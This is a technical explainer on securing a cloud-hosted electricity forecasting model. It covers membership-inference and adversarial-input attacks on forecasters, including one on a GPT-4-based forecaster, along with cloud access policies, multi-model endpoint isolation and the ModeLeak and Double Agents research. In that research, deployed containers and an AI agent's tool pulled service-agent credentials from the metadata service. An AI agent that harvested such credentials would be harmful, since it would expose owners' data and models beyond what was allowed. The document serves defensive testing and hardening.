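One person usually contributes thousands of records, and Johansson and colleagues multiply the record scores to get a score for the person. Twenty records that each scored 1.28 would give a combined score of about 140. Multiplying assumes that the records are independent, but records from overlapping windows are not, so the product overstates the evidence. The attacker can still use it to rank people by how likely they are to be members, and can set the cut-off by testing people known not to be members.

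### Results for EEG and electricity data

Johansson and colleagues tested EEG data (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), with three channels and one minute per patient, and hourly electricity use over 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. They describe the electricity customers as households, but they kept only those whose average hourly readings were between 200 and 2,000. These readings are far above a home's consumption, so many of the customers were probably businesses.

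In each run, they trained a forecasting model on 20 people and then tried to tell those people from 20 others. They tested an LSTM and N-HiTS, a newer network that forecasts at several time scales. Each model used 100 past steps to forecast the next 20, which gave 14,881 records per person. Each attack used 64 shadow models.

The table gives the share of true members that the best attack identified, averaged over five runs. In the strong version of the attack, the shadow models trained on data from random halves of the 40 people under test. In the weak version, they trained only on other people's data.

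| Data and model | Records, strong attack, 0.1% false positives | People, strong attack, no false positives | People, weak attack, no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 42% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 9% |

An owner who tested only single records could badly underestimate the risk to people. One likelihood-ratio attack against N-HiTS on EEG data found 7.4% of records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it identified every person with no false positives. EEG signals differ more between individuals than electricity use does, and the EEG model received three channels rather than one.

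The exact percentages are uncertain. Each run included only 20 outsiders, so the true false-positive rate could be several per cent even when none were observed. The 73% for electricity varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Every figure also somewhat overstates how well the attacks work, because it comes from the best of many attacks, chosen after the results were known.

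All the attacks require the attacker to know the model's architecture and training procedure and to have the person's true series, including the values that followed each window. The first requirement is realistic for a model trained with a public library's default settings. Most strangers could not meet the second, but a former energy supplier or anyone with a leaked copy of the meter readings could. The strong attack also requires the other candidates' data, so the weak attack better indicates what an outsider could do.

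The attacker needs only part of the series. On the EEG data, the strong attacks worked well with a small fraction of each person's records. Five per cent would be about 740 queries, fewer than the 2,000 each electricity customer may make a night.

Johansson and colleagues varied the forecast horizon from 5 to 80 steps on the electricity data and found that longer horizons increased the risk to single records. The effect on people was mixed. A neural-network classifier trained to spot members became more successful as the horizon grew, while the likelihood-ratio attacks peaked at around 20 steps. Risk fell as the training group grew from 10 to 20 and then 40 people. A model trained on 10,000 meters should therefore leak less about each household, but the experiments did not test groups near that size.

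### Inputs altered to spoil a forecast

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with small changes chosen to make the model's answer worse. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to a window $x$ and $y$ is the true outcome, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_t|\le\epsilon\,|x_t|\ \text{for every step }t$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change, for example to 10% of the reading. Someone who has the model file can calculate which way to shift each reading. A caller has to find out by sending queries, or work out the changes on a substitute model and hope that they also mislead the original.

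*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses neither the forecaster's parameters nor the true future values. The goal is to move the forecast toward a series of random noise. The attacker sends each window of past readings twice, once unchanged and once with a tiny random signal added, and uses the difference between the two forecasts to estimate how to shift each reading.

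The attack changed the data by at most 2% of its average value and was compared with random changes of the same size. On one electricity-transformer dataset, the attack raised the mean squared error of a forecaster built on GPT-4 by 30%, compared with 13% for random changes. For iTransformer, a network designed for forecasting, the attack raised the error by about 5%, which would have looked like a success if random changes had not raised it by about 6%.

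*TSFAdv* (2026) describes a query-based attack that alters the regular cycles in a series, such as the daily rise and fall of demand, instead of shifting readings one by one. Using at most 200 queries per attack, it achieved median improvements of 39% on a measure of distorted shape and 26% on a measure of wrong slopes across seven types of model. These figures measure improvement in the attack's performance, not the rise in ordinary forecasting error. The query count is more useful to an owner, because a nightly budget of 2,000 queries would allow ten such attacks.

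**Transferred attacks.** Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, designed changes to input readings using one type of neural forecaster and applied them to three others. They required an altered reading to have the same value in every overlapping window that contains it, a restriction earlier attacks had ignored. In the electricity company's nightly calls, each hourly reading appears in seven successive windows.

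With changes of up to 10%, the transferred attacks raised the mean squared error by an average of 6.5% on transformer data, 8.0% on electricity data and 2.1% on road traffic. When Su and colleagues designed the changes on the target itself, the increases were 10.9%, 25.7% and 9.5%. An 8% rise in mean squared error is only about a 4% rise in RMSE, enough to raise an RMSE of 0.40 kWh to about 0.42 kWh. A live attacker would probably raise the error less, because the method uses true outcomes and later windows that do not yet exist when a reading arrives.

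An attacker may do more damage by choosing when to attack. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) had full access to the forecasting model and altered fewer than 10% of time steps in household power data. They chose steps where the model's prediction intervals were widest, often at peak demand. At those steps, the RMSE was up to 2.42 times as high as under an existing attack that did not select its timing. Forecasts are usually less accurate at such times even without an attack, so part of the difference may come from the timing alone.

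### Who can alter the inputs

An authorised caller who sends a false window usually spoils only its own forecast. The danger is greater when someone other than the forecast's user supplies the inputs, or when the caller profits from an error. For example, a business that is paid for using less power than forecast would benefit from readings that raise its forecast.

*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) studies a case in which outsiders can influence the model's inputs. A mobile operator uses the traffic passing through each cell to forecast how much capacity the cell needs, so anyone with enough connected devices can add traffic, or remove it by disconnecting them. At each step, the simulated attacker estimated the coming traffic and queried the model three times, once each with the current reading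 unchanged, raised and lowered. The attacker then applied whichever change seemed most harmful, leaving earlier readings fixed.

The operator's average loss, a score that penalises both wasted and insufficient capacity, rose from 0.13 to 0.31 on data from Milan and from 0.13 to 0.23 on a second dataset when the attack made changes equal to 10% of peak traffic. In Milan, the share of forecasts that reserved too little capacity rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. The attack did more harm than random changes of the same size. However, the researchers simulated the attacker's traffic estimates by adding noise to the true future values, which favours the attacker.

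The electricity company has a similar weakness if its endpoint adds a temperature forecast from an outside supplier. One false temperature could affect every meter in a region and shift the forecasts in the same direction. If errors at 2,000 meters are independent and typically 0.40 kWh each, they largely cancel out, leaving an error of about 18 kWh in the hourly total. A bias of 0.02 kWh per meter adds 40 kWh. An attack that barely changes the error for each meter can seriously harm an electricity company that buys power for all of them.

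### Running both tests before release

The membership test needs households that were not in the model's training data, so it cannot be run on a final model trained on every meter. The electricity company can instead train a test model on 5,000 randomly chosen meters and hold out the other 5,000. It should split the data by meter rather than by window, so that no household appears in both groups. For the strong attack, it then trains shadow models on random halves of all 10,000 meters. For the weak attack, it needs to set aside some meters for the shadow models alone.

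The scores should use everything the endpoint returns, including any quantile forecasts. Johansson and colleagues did not test quantile forecasts, so an owner who offers them has no published result to rely on. The owner should report results by customer group, as in the extraction audit.

With 5,000 outsiders, the company can set the cut-off so that five of them are false positives, a rate of 0.1%. Guessing would also flag about five of the 5,000 members. If the attack flags 500 members, it identifies 10% of the total while rarely flagging an outsider. The company should choose its limit for release before it sees the scores. When membership is sensitive, any clear excess over guessing should delay release, even if only the strong attack produces it, but the company can record the result and go ahead if membership reveals almost nothing.

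To test altered inputs, the owner first lists who can change which values. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) usefully limits both the share of time steps the attacker may alter and the size of each change, which it scales to the variation in the series. It also separates attacks that cause any large error from attacks that steer the forecast toward a chosen result, such as an underestimate of demand at 6 p.m.

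The owner then measures the model's error on clean inputs, randomly changed inputs, inputs altered by a query-based attack, and inputs altered using the audit's substitute model. A reading altered in one window must keep its altered value in later windows that include it, and the attacker must not see future outcomes. Because the owner has the model file, it can also run an attack with full access to the model, which gives a rough upper limit on the harm. If that attack does little harm, the weaker ones are unlikely to matter.

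Release should wait if someone who can realistically alter the inputs could cause an error too large for the forecast's users to handle. For the electricity supplier, a sensible limit is the reserve it buys to cover ordinary errors in the regional total. A large error that requires control of every meter is less urgent than a moderate one that requires only a single false temperature feed. Checking the temperature feed against another weather source may solve the second problem without any change to the model.

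### Remedies in training

Training on data from more people is the most attractive remedy for membership leakage, since it usually does not make forecasts worse, but the owner may have no more data to add. Early stopping also has little downside. It ends training when the error on a separate set of people stops falling, before the model fits its training data too closely.

Early stopping alone does not prevent membership inference, which exploits the gap between a model's error on training data and on new data. Johansson and colleagues used early stopping in all their main experiments, including the one in which they identified every EEG patient. They conclude that it prevented overfitting, but N-HiTS still had an average absolute error about 20% lower on its training customers than on new ones in the electricity data, and 44% lower in the EEG data.

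Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can affect the trained model. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, and any set $O$ of possible trained models, the training method $T$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[T(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[T(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the difference between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values of either mean stronger protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits each training example's influence on each update and then adds random noise to the update.

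Johansson and colleagues tested DP-SGD with N-HiTS on the electricity data. At the highest noise level, the share of records their strongest attack found fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the model's average absolute error rose by 19%. A slightly lower noise level reduced accuracy by 11%, and the attack still found 4.9% of records. They did not repeat the attack with people rather than individual records as the target, though an owner of household data would need that result most.

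The standard privacy calculation does not fit forecasting, because one reading can appear in many training windows, sometimes as an input and sometimes as the value to predict. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, worked out guarantees that take this into account. If a series has $N_t$ steps, the chance that a randomly drawn window contains a particular reading is at most

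$$r=\frac{L+H}{N_t-H+1}$$

For two years of hourly data and the electricity model's windows, $r$ is about 1.1%. They also found that privacy is better when each batch takes one window from each of many series rather than many windows from a few.

On road-traffic data, their version of DP-SGD raised DeepAR's error from 0.124 to 0.145 (17%) at $\varepsilon=1$ and to 0.157 (27%) at $\varepsilon=0.5$. This error measure covers the whole range of forecast outcomes, not just the central forecast. Even at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the more private setting, the model did much better than repeating the previous season's values, which scored 0.251.

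These figures are for protecting one time step, which could hide what a household used in a particular hour but not whether the model was trained on its two-year history. Schuchardt and colleagues also derive guarantees for longer stretches and for all the steps to which a person contributed. An owner who wants to prevent membership inference on households needs a guarantee that covers the whole series, which will probably reduce accuracy more than protecting a single hour.

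None of these privacy measures is designed to stop altered inputs. The usual training remedy is adversarial training, in which the owner adds altered windows to the training data with the correct outcomes. Miermont and colleagues suggest that the resulting increase in loss on clean data could be modest. When they retrained models entirely on attacked traffic, with changes of 10% of peak traffic, the loss on clean data rose by 0.06 for the more accurate of their two realistic attackers and by 0.10 for random changes. The increase from random changes also matters to owners who retrain automatically on incoming data, because an attacker could degrade the next version of the model with random noise, without querying the endpoint.

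## Deciding who may call the endpoint

Extraction, membership inference and query-based attacks all depend on calls that the cloud service accepts. For each call, the service identifies the principal that sent it (authentication) and checks whether that principal may make it (authorisation). If the owner sets up both correctly, only customers and people who steal a customer's credentials can attempt these attacks.

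### One call on SageMaker

A customer's program holds an access key ID, which names the principal, and a secret key. According to AWS's *InvokeEndpoint*, SageMaker authenticates each call with Signature Version 4, a scheme in which the program proves that it has the secret key without sending it. The program writes the time, the address and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the request into a text $T$, then computes

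$$\begin{aligned}k&=\mathrm{H}(\mathrm{H}(\mathrm{H}(\mathrm{H}(\text{AWS4}\Vert s,\ \text{date}),\ \text{region}),\ \text{service}),\ \text{aws4\_request})\\ \text{signature}&=\mathrm{H}(k,\ T)\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ is the secret key, and $\mathrm{H}(a,b)$ is HMAC-SHA256, a function that turns a message $b$ into a code that nobody can compute without the key $a$. AWS does the same calculation and compares the signatures. If anyone changes a single reading in the lookback window in transit, the signatures differ and AWS rejects the call. AWS also rejects most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their stated time. These checks don't stop a thief who has $s$, because the thief can use it to sign new requests.

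An endpoint's address contains its name but not the AWS account that owns it, so SageMaker works out the account from the caller's credentials. If an electricity customer signed a call with a key from its own AWS account, SageMaker would look for the endpoint in that account and not find it. The electricity company therefore has to create a role in its own account for each customer, or put its own program in front of the endpoint. A role gives the customer's program temporary credentials, which last an hour by default, so the company doesn't have to issue a permanent key.

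When AWS describes endpoints as "not public", it is referring to the account check. Calls still cross the public network by default, according to AWS's *Internetwork Traffic Privacy*.

Once SageMaker has identified the principal, it checks the policies that apply. AWS refuses the call unless a policy statement allows the action `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint`, and any statement that denies the action overrides those that allow it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* shows that a statement can limit this action to a named endpoint, to endpoints with a given tag (a label such as `customer=1`), or to a given model on an endpoint that holds several. Tags save work when there are many endpoints, but anyone who can edit them can change who has access.

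AWS classifies `InvokeEndpoint` as a "Read" action. If a company gives an auditor every read-level SageMaker action, the auditor can also request forecasts.

Anyone with permission to call an endpoint can also set some options in the request. If the company is testing a new model version on 5% of calls, a customer can name that version in the request and send all their calls to it. On an endpoint with an explanation tool, another option lets the caller override the owner's setting for when to return explanations. AWS lists no condition that restricts either option, so a version that customers should not reach needs its own endpoint.

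Since May 21, 2026, SageMaker endpoints have also accepted calls in the format of OpenAI's API, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports OpenAI-compatible APIs for inference endpoints* (2026). These calls carry a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who holds it. AWS's *Invoke endpoints with OpenAI-compatible APIs* explains that the caller's program creates the token without contacting AWS, by signing a request in advance. The token lasts 12 hours unless the program sets a shorter time, and it carries all the permissions of the identity that signed it.

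Calls made with a bearer token require a second permission, `sagemaker:CallWithBearerToken`, which the owner cannot limit to one endpoint. The owner of a conventional forecasting model can withhold this permission, because the new format is for chat requests, which conventional forecasting models don't need.

### Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning

On Google's platform, the caller sends an access token that usually expires after an hour. Google's ready-made roles often include more permissions than a caller needs. Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Agent Platform のアクセス制御*, the Japanese edition of its access guide, suggests a custom role that contains only `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`, which lets a program request forecasts but not change the endpoint.

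The owner can grant a role for a whole project or for a single resource. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* warns that a project-level grant applies to every resource in the project. Google Cloud's *Control access to Agent Platform endpoints* shows how to use a beta API to attach a policy to one endpoint. Google adds the grants together, so an endpoint policy that names only customer 1 does not shut out someone who already has the prediction permission for the whole project. The owner therefore has to check the project-level grants first.

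Microsoft's *Authenticate clients for online endpoints* lists three credentials that the owner of an Azure endpoint can choose from: a key, an Azure Machine Learning token, or a token from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The default is a key, which is a fixed string that works until someone replaces it and does not show which caller sent it. If the five electricity customers shared an endpoint, they would all hold the same key, and the company could not cut off one customer without issuing a new key to the other four.

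With Entra tokens, Azure checks the caller's own permissions. The owner can grant permission to request forecasts from a single endpoint, which is separate from permission to manage it. Microsoft supports Entra tokens only on endpoints whose servers it manages. An owner who hosts the model on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that the owner runs) must use keys or Azure Machine Learning tokens.

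| | SageMaker AI | Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's credential | Signature on each call, or a token of up to 12 hours | Access token, usually one hour | Static key by default, or an expiring token |
| What allows a forecast | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint` | `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` | Scoring permission with an Entra token; otherwise the key or token itself |
| Limit to one endpoint | Endpoint named in the caller's policy | Policy attached to the endpoint | Role granted on the endpoint, or that endpoint's key |

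Although AWS calls are signed, a permanent user's secret key has no expiry date. If it leaks, it is as dangerous as a leaked Azure key and may give access to far more than one endpoint. On every platform, a temporary credential issued to one named caller is safer.

### A policy for five customers and an operations team

Suppose the electricity company replaces its single model with five, each tuned on one customer's meters, and hosts them on endpoints named `forecast-c1` to `forecast-c5`. Customer 1's role needs only this policy:

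```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:sagemaker:eu-west-1:111122223333:endpoint/forecast-c1"
  }]
}
```

Because AWS refuses everything else by default, customer 1 cannot call `forecast-c2`, list the company's endpoints, start a batch job or read the model artifact in S3. This holds only if no other policy adds permissions to the same role.

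The operations team needs permission to deploy models but not to request forecasts. It also does not need to download the model artifacts, because the hosting identity fetches them.

| Principal | Allow | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1's program | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint` on `forecast-c1` | No statement needed |
| Operations team | `sagemaker:CreateModel`, `CreateEndpointConfig`, `CreateEndpoint` and `UpdateEndpoint`; `iam:PassRole` for the hosting role only | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint*`, `sagemaker:CallWithBearerToken`, `sagemaker:CreateTransformJob`; `s3:GetObject` on the artifact bucket |
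| Automatic release test | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint` on all five endpoints | `s3:GetObject` on the artifact bucket |

The asterisk after `InvokeEndpoint` also covers SageMaker's asynchronous and streaming calls, so a deny statement that uses it blocks every variant, but an allow statement would grant calls that the owner may not have considered. The separate release test lets the company check a new deployment without giving the operations team permission to call the endpoint.

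The operations team still has indirect ways to access the models and forecasts. A team member could deploy a container that uses the hosting identity's permissions to copy the artifact elsewhere, so the company also has to restrict which containers and roles the team can use. The team can also switch on data capture, which saves an endpoint's requests and responses to an S3 bucket. Anyone who can read that bucket gets matched inputs and forecasts from all five customers without calling the endpoint, so the team should not have read access to it.

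The permissions people need to work in the AWS web console can undo the separation. The console policy in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI identity-based policy examples* grants `sagemaker:*` on every resource and lets users create roles and attach policies to them. A team member with those rights could create a role that lacks the deny statements and use it to call the endpoints. AWS notes that people who use only the command line or API do not need the console's minimum permissions, so a deployment script is easier to restrict than a console user.

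Even a perfect policy does not stop customer 1 from using its permitted calls to copy `forecast-c1`. Giving each customer a separate model limits the loss, because the copy contains only what `forecast-c1` learned. But if the company started all five models from one trained on all 10,000 meters, the copy may reflect patterns in the other customers' data.

### Endpoints that hold several models

Five endpoints need at least five servers, so the company may prefer to share one endpoint among its models. A SageMaker multi-model endpoint can host up to thousands of models, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Multi-Model Endpoints using XGBoost*, and loads them from a folder in S3 when callers request them. The caller names the model file in the `TargetModel` field.

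By default, anyone allowed to call the endpoint can use any model that the hosting identity can download from the storage prefix (the folder path), as AWS's *Multi-Model Endpoint Security* explains. If the company stores its models as `c1/model.tar.gz` and `c2/model.tar.gz`, customer 1 can get customer 2's forecasts by changing one character in the requested path. The folder may also contain old versions and unfinished experiments. Customers can call these too if they are compatible, because a model saved under the prefix needs no separate deployment.

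The owner can close this gap by adding a condition to customer 1's allow statement:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "sagemaker:TargetModel": "c1/model.tar.gz" }
}
```

AWS's example uses patterns such as `company_a/*`, which don't need editing when file names change. The slash is important because without it, a pattern such as `c1*` would also match the folder of a future customer called `c10`.

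The condition belongs in an allow statement. AWS lists `sagemaker:TargetModel` for ordinary calls but not for asynchronous or streaming ones. If a call lacks the field, an allow statement with this condition does not apply, and AWS refuses the call. If the policy instead allowed every type of call and denied customer 2's folder, the deny statement would not apply to a call without the field, and AWS would let it through.

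AWS's alternative is to give each endpoint a narrower prefix. One multi-model endpoint for `c1/` and another for `c2/` would separate the customers without a condition, and each could still hold several models for its customer. However, the company would then need one endpoint per customer, which would remove most of the saving.

A multi-container endpoint can hold up to 15 containers, each with its own software, according to AWS's *Invoke a multi-container endpoint with direct invocation*. The caller selects one with the `TargetContainerHostname` field. AWS's *Security with multi-container endpoints with direct invocation* states that permission to call the endpoint covers every container by default, and recommends restricting it with the `sagemaker:TargetContainerHostname` condition key.

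AWS's documentation is inconsistent about this key. The list of SageMaker condition keys omits it, and the sample policies for restricting the container in *Multi-container endpoints* check `sagemaker:TargetModel` instead. An owner should test the condition with real calls before relying on it. If the key has no effect, an allow statement that depends on it will probably block legitimate calls too, and an engineer in a hurry may fix that by deleting the condition. Different customers' models should not share a multi-container endpoint until a test shows that the restriction works.

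SageMaker also has inference components, which let several models share an endpoint, each with its own allocation of computing power. AWS lists the component as a resource that a policy can name, so the owner can restrict customer 1 to its own component without relying on `TargetModel`. On Google's platform, an endpoint can also contain several deployed models, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. The owner grants access to the whole endpoint there, so customers who must not see each other's models should have separate endpoints.

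### Separate endpoints or a shared gateway

A gateway is a program between customers and the endpoint that checks who is calling and passes on their requests. Pelts and Fox compare ways of using one in *Implementing SaaS Tenant Isolation Using Amazon SageMaker Endpoints and IAM*. In their designs, the customer calls Amazon's API Gateway, which starts a short program that calls SageMaker.

The safest design gives each customer its own gateway program, role and endpoint. Each role allows calls only to that customer's endpoint, so a bug cannot send customer 1's request to customer 2's model. A thief who takes over one program also gains access to only one model. Pelts and Fox also expect more consistent response times and failures that affect one customer at a time.

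The main disadvantage of separate endpoints is cost. If each electricity forecast takes 0.3 to 1 second, as is typical for DeepAR, a server that handles one at a time finishes a customer's nightly 2,000 in 10 to 33 minutes and sits idle for more than 23 hours a day. One shared server could do all 10,000 forecasts for the five customers in under three hours, so separate endpoints cost about five times as much in server time. That may be acceptable for five customers but probably not for 500, which could also put the company over AWS's limit on the number of endpoints.

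A shared multi-model endpoint saves this money but weakens isolation. The models share a container's memory and a storage volume, so a flaw in the container could expose all of them. The risk is greater if customers can supply their own models or code than if the company builds every model itself. Rarely used models also respond slowly to the first call because SageMaker has to load them, but a delay of some seconds hardly matters for nightly forecasts.

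Sharing a gateway creates a further problem: SageMaker no longer knows which customer is calling. If the gateway makes every call under one role, SageMaker sees the same principal each time, and its policies cannot tell customer 1 from customer 2. A single mistake in the gateway's code can then give one customer another's forecasts. Pelts and Fox restore the distinction with session tags, which are labels attached to temporary credentials:

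1. The customer's program sends the gateway a signed token that states which customer it belongs to.
2. The gateway checks the token's signature and reads the customer's identifier.
3. It requests temporary credentials from AWS, tagged with that identifier.
4. It calls SageMaker with those credentials.
5. AWS allows the call only if the requested model's file name matches the tag. For a customer tagged `c1`, the file must be `c1.tar.gz`.

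With this arrangement, a gateway that accidentally requests `c2.tar.gz` on behalf of customer 1 is refused. The sample policy applies to every endpoint in the account, so an owner should replace the asterisk in its `Resource` line with the name of the intended endpoint.

The tags do not help against a thief who takes over the gateway, because the gateway can request credentials tagged for any customer. They also fail if the gateway reads the identifier from a part of the request that the customer can edit. SageMaker's free-text field for custom attributes is unsuitable for this reason, since the service forwards whatever the caller writes in it.

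Pelts and Fox also describe a compromise in which customers share the gateway but have separate endpoints, and AWS compares the tag with the endpoint's name instead of a file name. This keeps the models separate in memory but still requires a server for each customer. For the electricity company, with five customers, separate endpoints are worth paying for if the models are valuable. A company with hundreds of small customers will usually have to share an endpoint among them, and should then work on the tags and on testing the gateway.

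### Private network access

An owner can let programs reach SageMaker through a private connection instead of the public internet. AWS calls this connection an interface VPC endpoint. A VPC (virtual private cloud) is a customer's own section of Amazon's network. The interface VPC endpoint only provides a connection to SageMaker, and is separate from the endpoint that hosts the model.

The owner can attach a policy to the private connection. An example policy in AWS's *Connect to SageMaker AI Within your VPC* allows everyone who uses the connection to call one endpoint, `myEndpoint`, and nothing else. A call through the connection must satisfy both this policy and the caller's own, so the connection's policy can restrict a caller's access but not extend it.

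However, AWS warns that people outside the private network can still reach SageMaker over the internet after the owner sets up a private connection. To prevent this, the owner has to add a condition to the policies of every user, group and role with access to SageMaker. `aws:SourceVpc` accepts calls only from a named private network, and `aws:sourceVpce` only from a named private connection. A similar condition, `aws:SourceIp`, accepts calls only from listed internet addresses. With the private-network conditions in place, staff can no longer perform the restricted operations in the web console, so owners may be tempted to make exceptions.

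AWS does not support policies on the private connection for prediction calls made through its FIPS addresses, which use cryptography approved under a US federal standard. An organisation that has to use those addresses must put all its restrictions in the callers' own policies.

Network limits restrict where a call can come from but don't identify the caller. If customer 1's program and customer 2's program both run inside the permitted network, or both go through the gateway, a network condition can't distinguish them. It also doesn't protect against a compromised program inside the network. Its main benefit is that stolen credentials don't work outside the network. The electricity company's customers are outside its network, so it could let them reach only the gateway and require the gateway to use the private connection. Someone who copied the gateway's credentials would then also need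 access to the company's network.

### Stolen credentials and tests for common failures

A thief with customer 1's credentials can do whatever customer 1 can, and the calls appear under customer 1's name. The longer the credentials last, the more forecasts the thief can collect. At one forecast a second, credentials that last 12 hours let the thief collect 43,200 forecasts, as many as customer 1 receives in three weeks. Credentials that last five minutes limit the thief to 300, which is still enough to copy a linear model.

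AWS recommends that programs create a bearer token when they need it and never store it on disk, in configuration files or in logs. The token stops working when its own lifetime ends or when the credentials that signed it expire, whichever comes first. SageMaker checks the signer's permissions when a token arrives, so the owner can disable a stolen token by removing the signer's permission to call the endpoint.

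AWS's policy checker, IAM Access Analyzer, runs more than 100 checks on a policy, but it has no record of which customer owns which model. The company has to test whether customers can call only their own models by making real calls from a test account set up like a customer's.

| Failure | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A wildcard in the customer's policy covers every endpoint | Call another customer's endpoint and a newly created dummy endpoint | AWS refuses both |
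| A multi-model policy has no target-model condition | Request another customer's file, then a harmless test model saved under the same prefix | AWS refuses both |
| A long-lived key has leaked | Search code and configuration files for keys, list keys by age, and try a test key from an outside network | No stored keys, no old keys without an owner, and a refusal |
| A shared gateway calls under one role for everybody | Sign in as customer 1 and put customer 2's identifier in every field the caller can edit; then call SageMaker with the gateway's role and no tag | No forecast from customer 2's model, and a refusal of the untagged call |
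| Callers can bypass the private connection | Call SageMaker's public address with valid credentials | AWS refuses |
| The operations team can obtain forecasts | Use the team's role to call an endpoint and to start a batch job | AWS refuses both |

For each test, the tester should confirm that the refusal is an access-denied error and that the same request succeeds under the right identity. Otherwise, the tester may mistake an error caused by a misspelt endpoint name for evidence that the policy works. The company should repeat the tests whenever it adds a customer, because a new folder or endpoint name can match a pattern in an old policy.

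## Restricting the accounts under which hosted models run

Access rules for callers, however strict, do not limit what the code behind the endpoint can read. A deployed model runs as a program in a container, and any code in that container can read whatever the hosting identity can read, whether it comes from the company, a downloaded library or an intruder.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a running model, like a training job, has the permissions of its own identity. An engineer who is not allowed to open the meter readings could therefore deploy a container that reads them. The code needs no password because cloud machines have a metadata service, an internal address that issues temporary credentials to programs running on the machine. Malicious code can use these credentials itself or send them to someone outside.

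### The ModeLeak flaws in Vertex AI

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how much a poorly restricted account can expose. It describes two flaws in Vertex AI, one in training and one in hosting.

Vertex AI runs a customer's training code in a tenant project, which Google runs for a single customer project. By default, the code ran under a service agent, an account that Google creates so that its services can work with the customer's resources. The researchers submitted a job containing their own code and gained use of this account. It could read, change and delete files in all of the project's storage buckets and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

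The attack required only `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, the permission to start a custom training job. A data scientist who had that permission but was not allowed to open the company's data could have obtained all of it. The account could also download private software images from Google's internal repositories.

The researchers exported a harmless model, changed its container image, imported it again and deployed it to an endpoint. The new container gave them a remote connection to the tenant project, under an account that Google used for online predictions. The account was read-only, but it could read every deployment in the project, so the researchers were able to download the container images and model files of all the deployed models, including other teams' models. They also copied the fine-tuned weights of language models, which Google's console did not let users export.

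The stolen files would have included any forecasting model on an endpoint in that project. The thief would not have needed an account with the company, because in Unit 42's scenario an attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public repository and a data scientist deploys it without knowing it is poisoned. Unit 42 showed in a test project that the attack was possible, but did not show that anyone had stolen models this way.

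### What Google fixed

Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both issues but does not describe the fixes. Google Cloud still warns that permission to start training jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery. The default account for training code can still read, write and delete stored files. An owner who keeps that default should give the permission only to people who may see and change all the data in the project.

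Later research found that even read-only users can sometimes reach the same account. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads training work over several machines. A user with the ordinary Viewer role could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine and take the service agent's credentials. With these, the researchers could read and write storage and BigQuery data, but could not change permissions. Google told them that the service was "working as intended". A Ray cluster in the same project as a forecasting endpoint could therefore expose the model's files and training data, though the endpoint alone does not create this weakness.

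### Default identities for AI agents

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) examines a different product, Agent Engine, which hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Any call to the agent then returned the credentials of its default service agent, which could read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

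After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also changed the deployment process that the researchers had used. It mainly advised customers to replace the default identity with a service account that they create and restrict. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the software images that Google supplies to customers.

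The default identity in this research is for agents, and forecasting endpoints do not run under it. The broad token settings that Unit 42 criticises also apply to agents and not to these endpoints. They could let an agent reach Gmail and Google Drive if someone also granted it permission there. A forecaster is at risk indirectly if an agent runs in the same project. For example, if the electricity company deployed an agent there to answer questions about bills, the agent could use its default identity to read the forecaster's artifact and the meter readings from the project's buckets. The advice to supply a restricted account applies to both agents and forecasting endpoints.

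### Defaults on the three platforms

| | SageMaker AI | Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default hosting identity | None until the customer names a role; the console creates one with a broad policy | An account that Google manages | A managed identity that Azure creates with the endpoint |
| What it can read | Files in any bucket with "sagemaker" in its name, under the broad policy | The deployed model's artifact; Google tells customers not to rely on more | Usually the workspace's default storage account |
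| How to narrow it | Replace the policy with access to one artifact | Attach a custom service account | Supply an identity with narrower roles |

On SageMaker, the broad `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` policy grants more access than its bucket-name rule suggests. AWS notes that the rule also matches the names of individual files, and that a role with this policy can list the contents of any bucket, even one whose files it cannot open. A thief can learn from file names alone which customers have models and where to look next.

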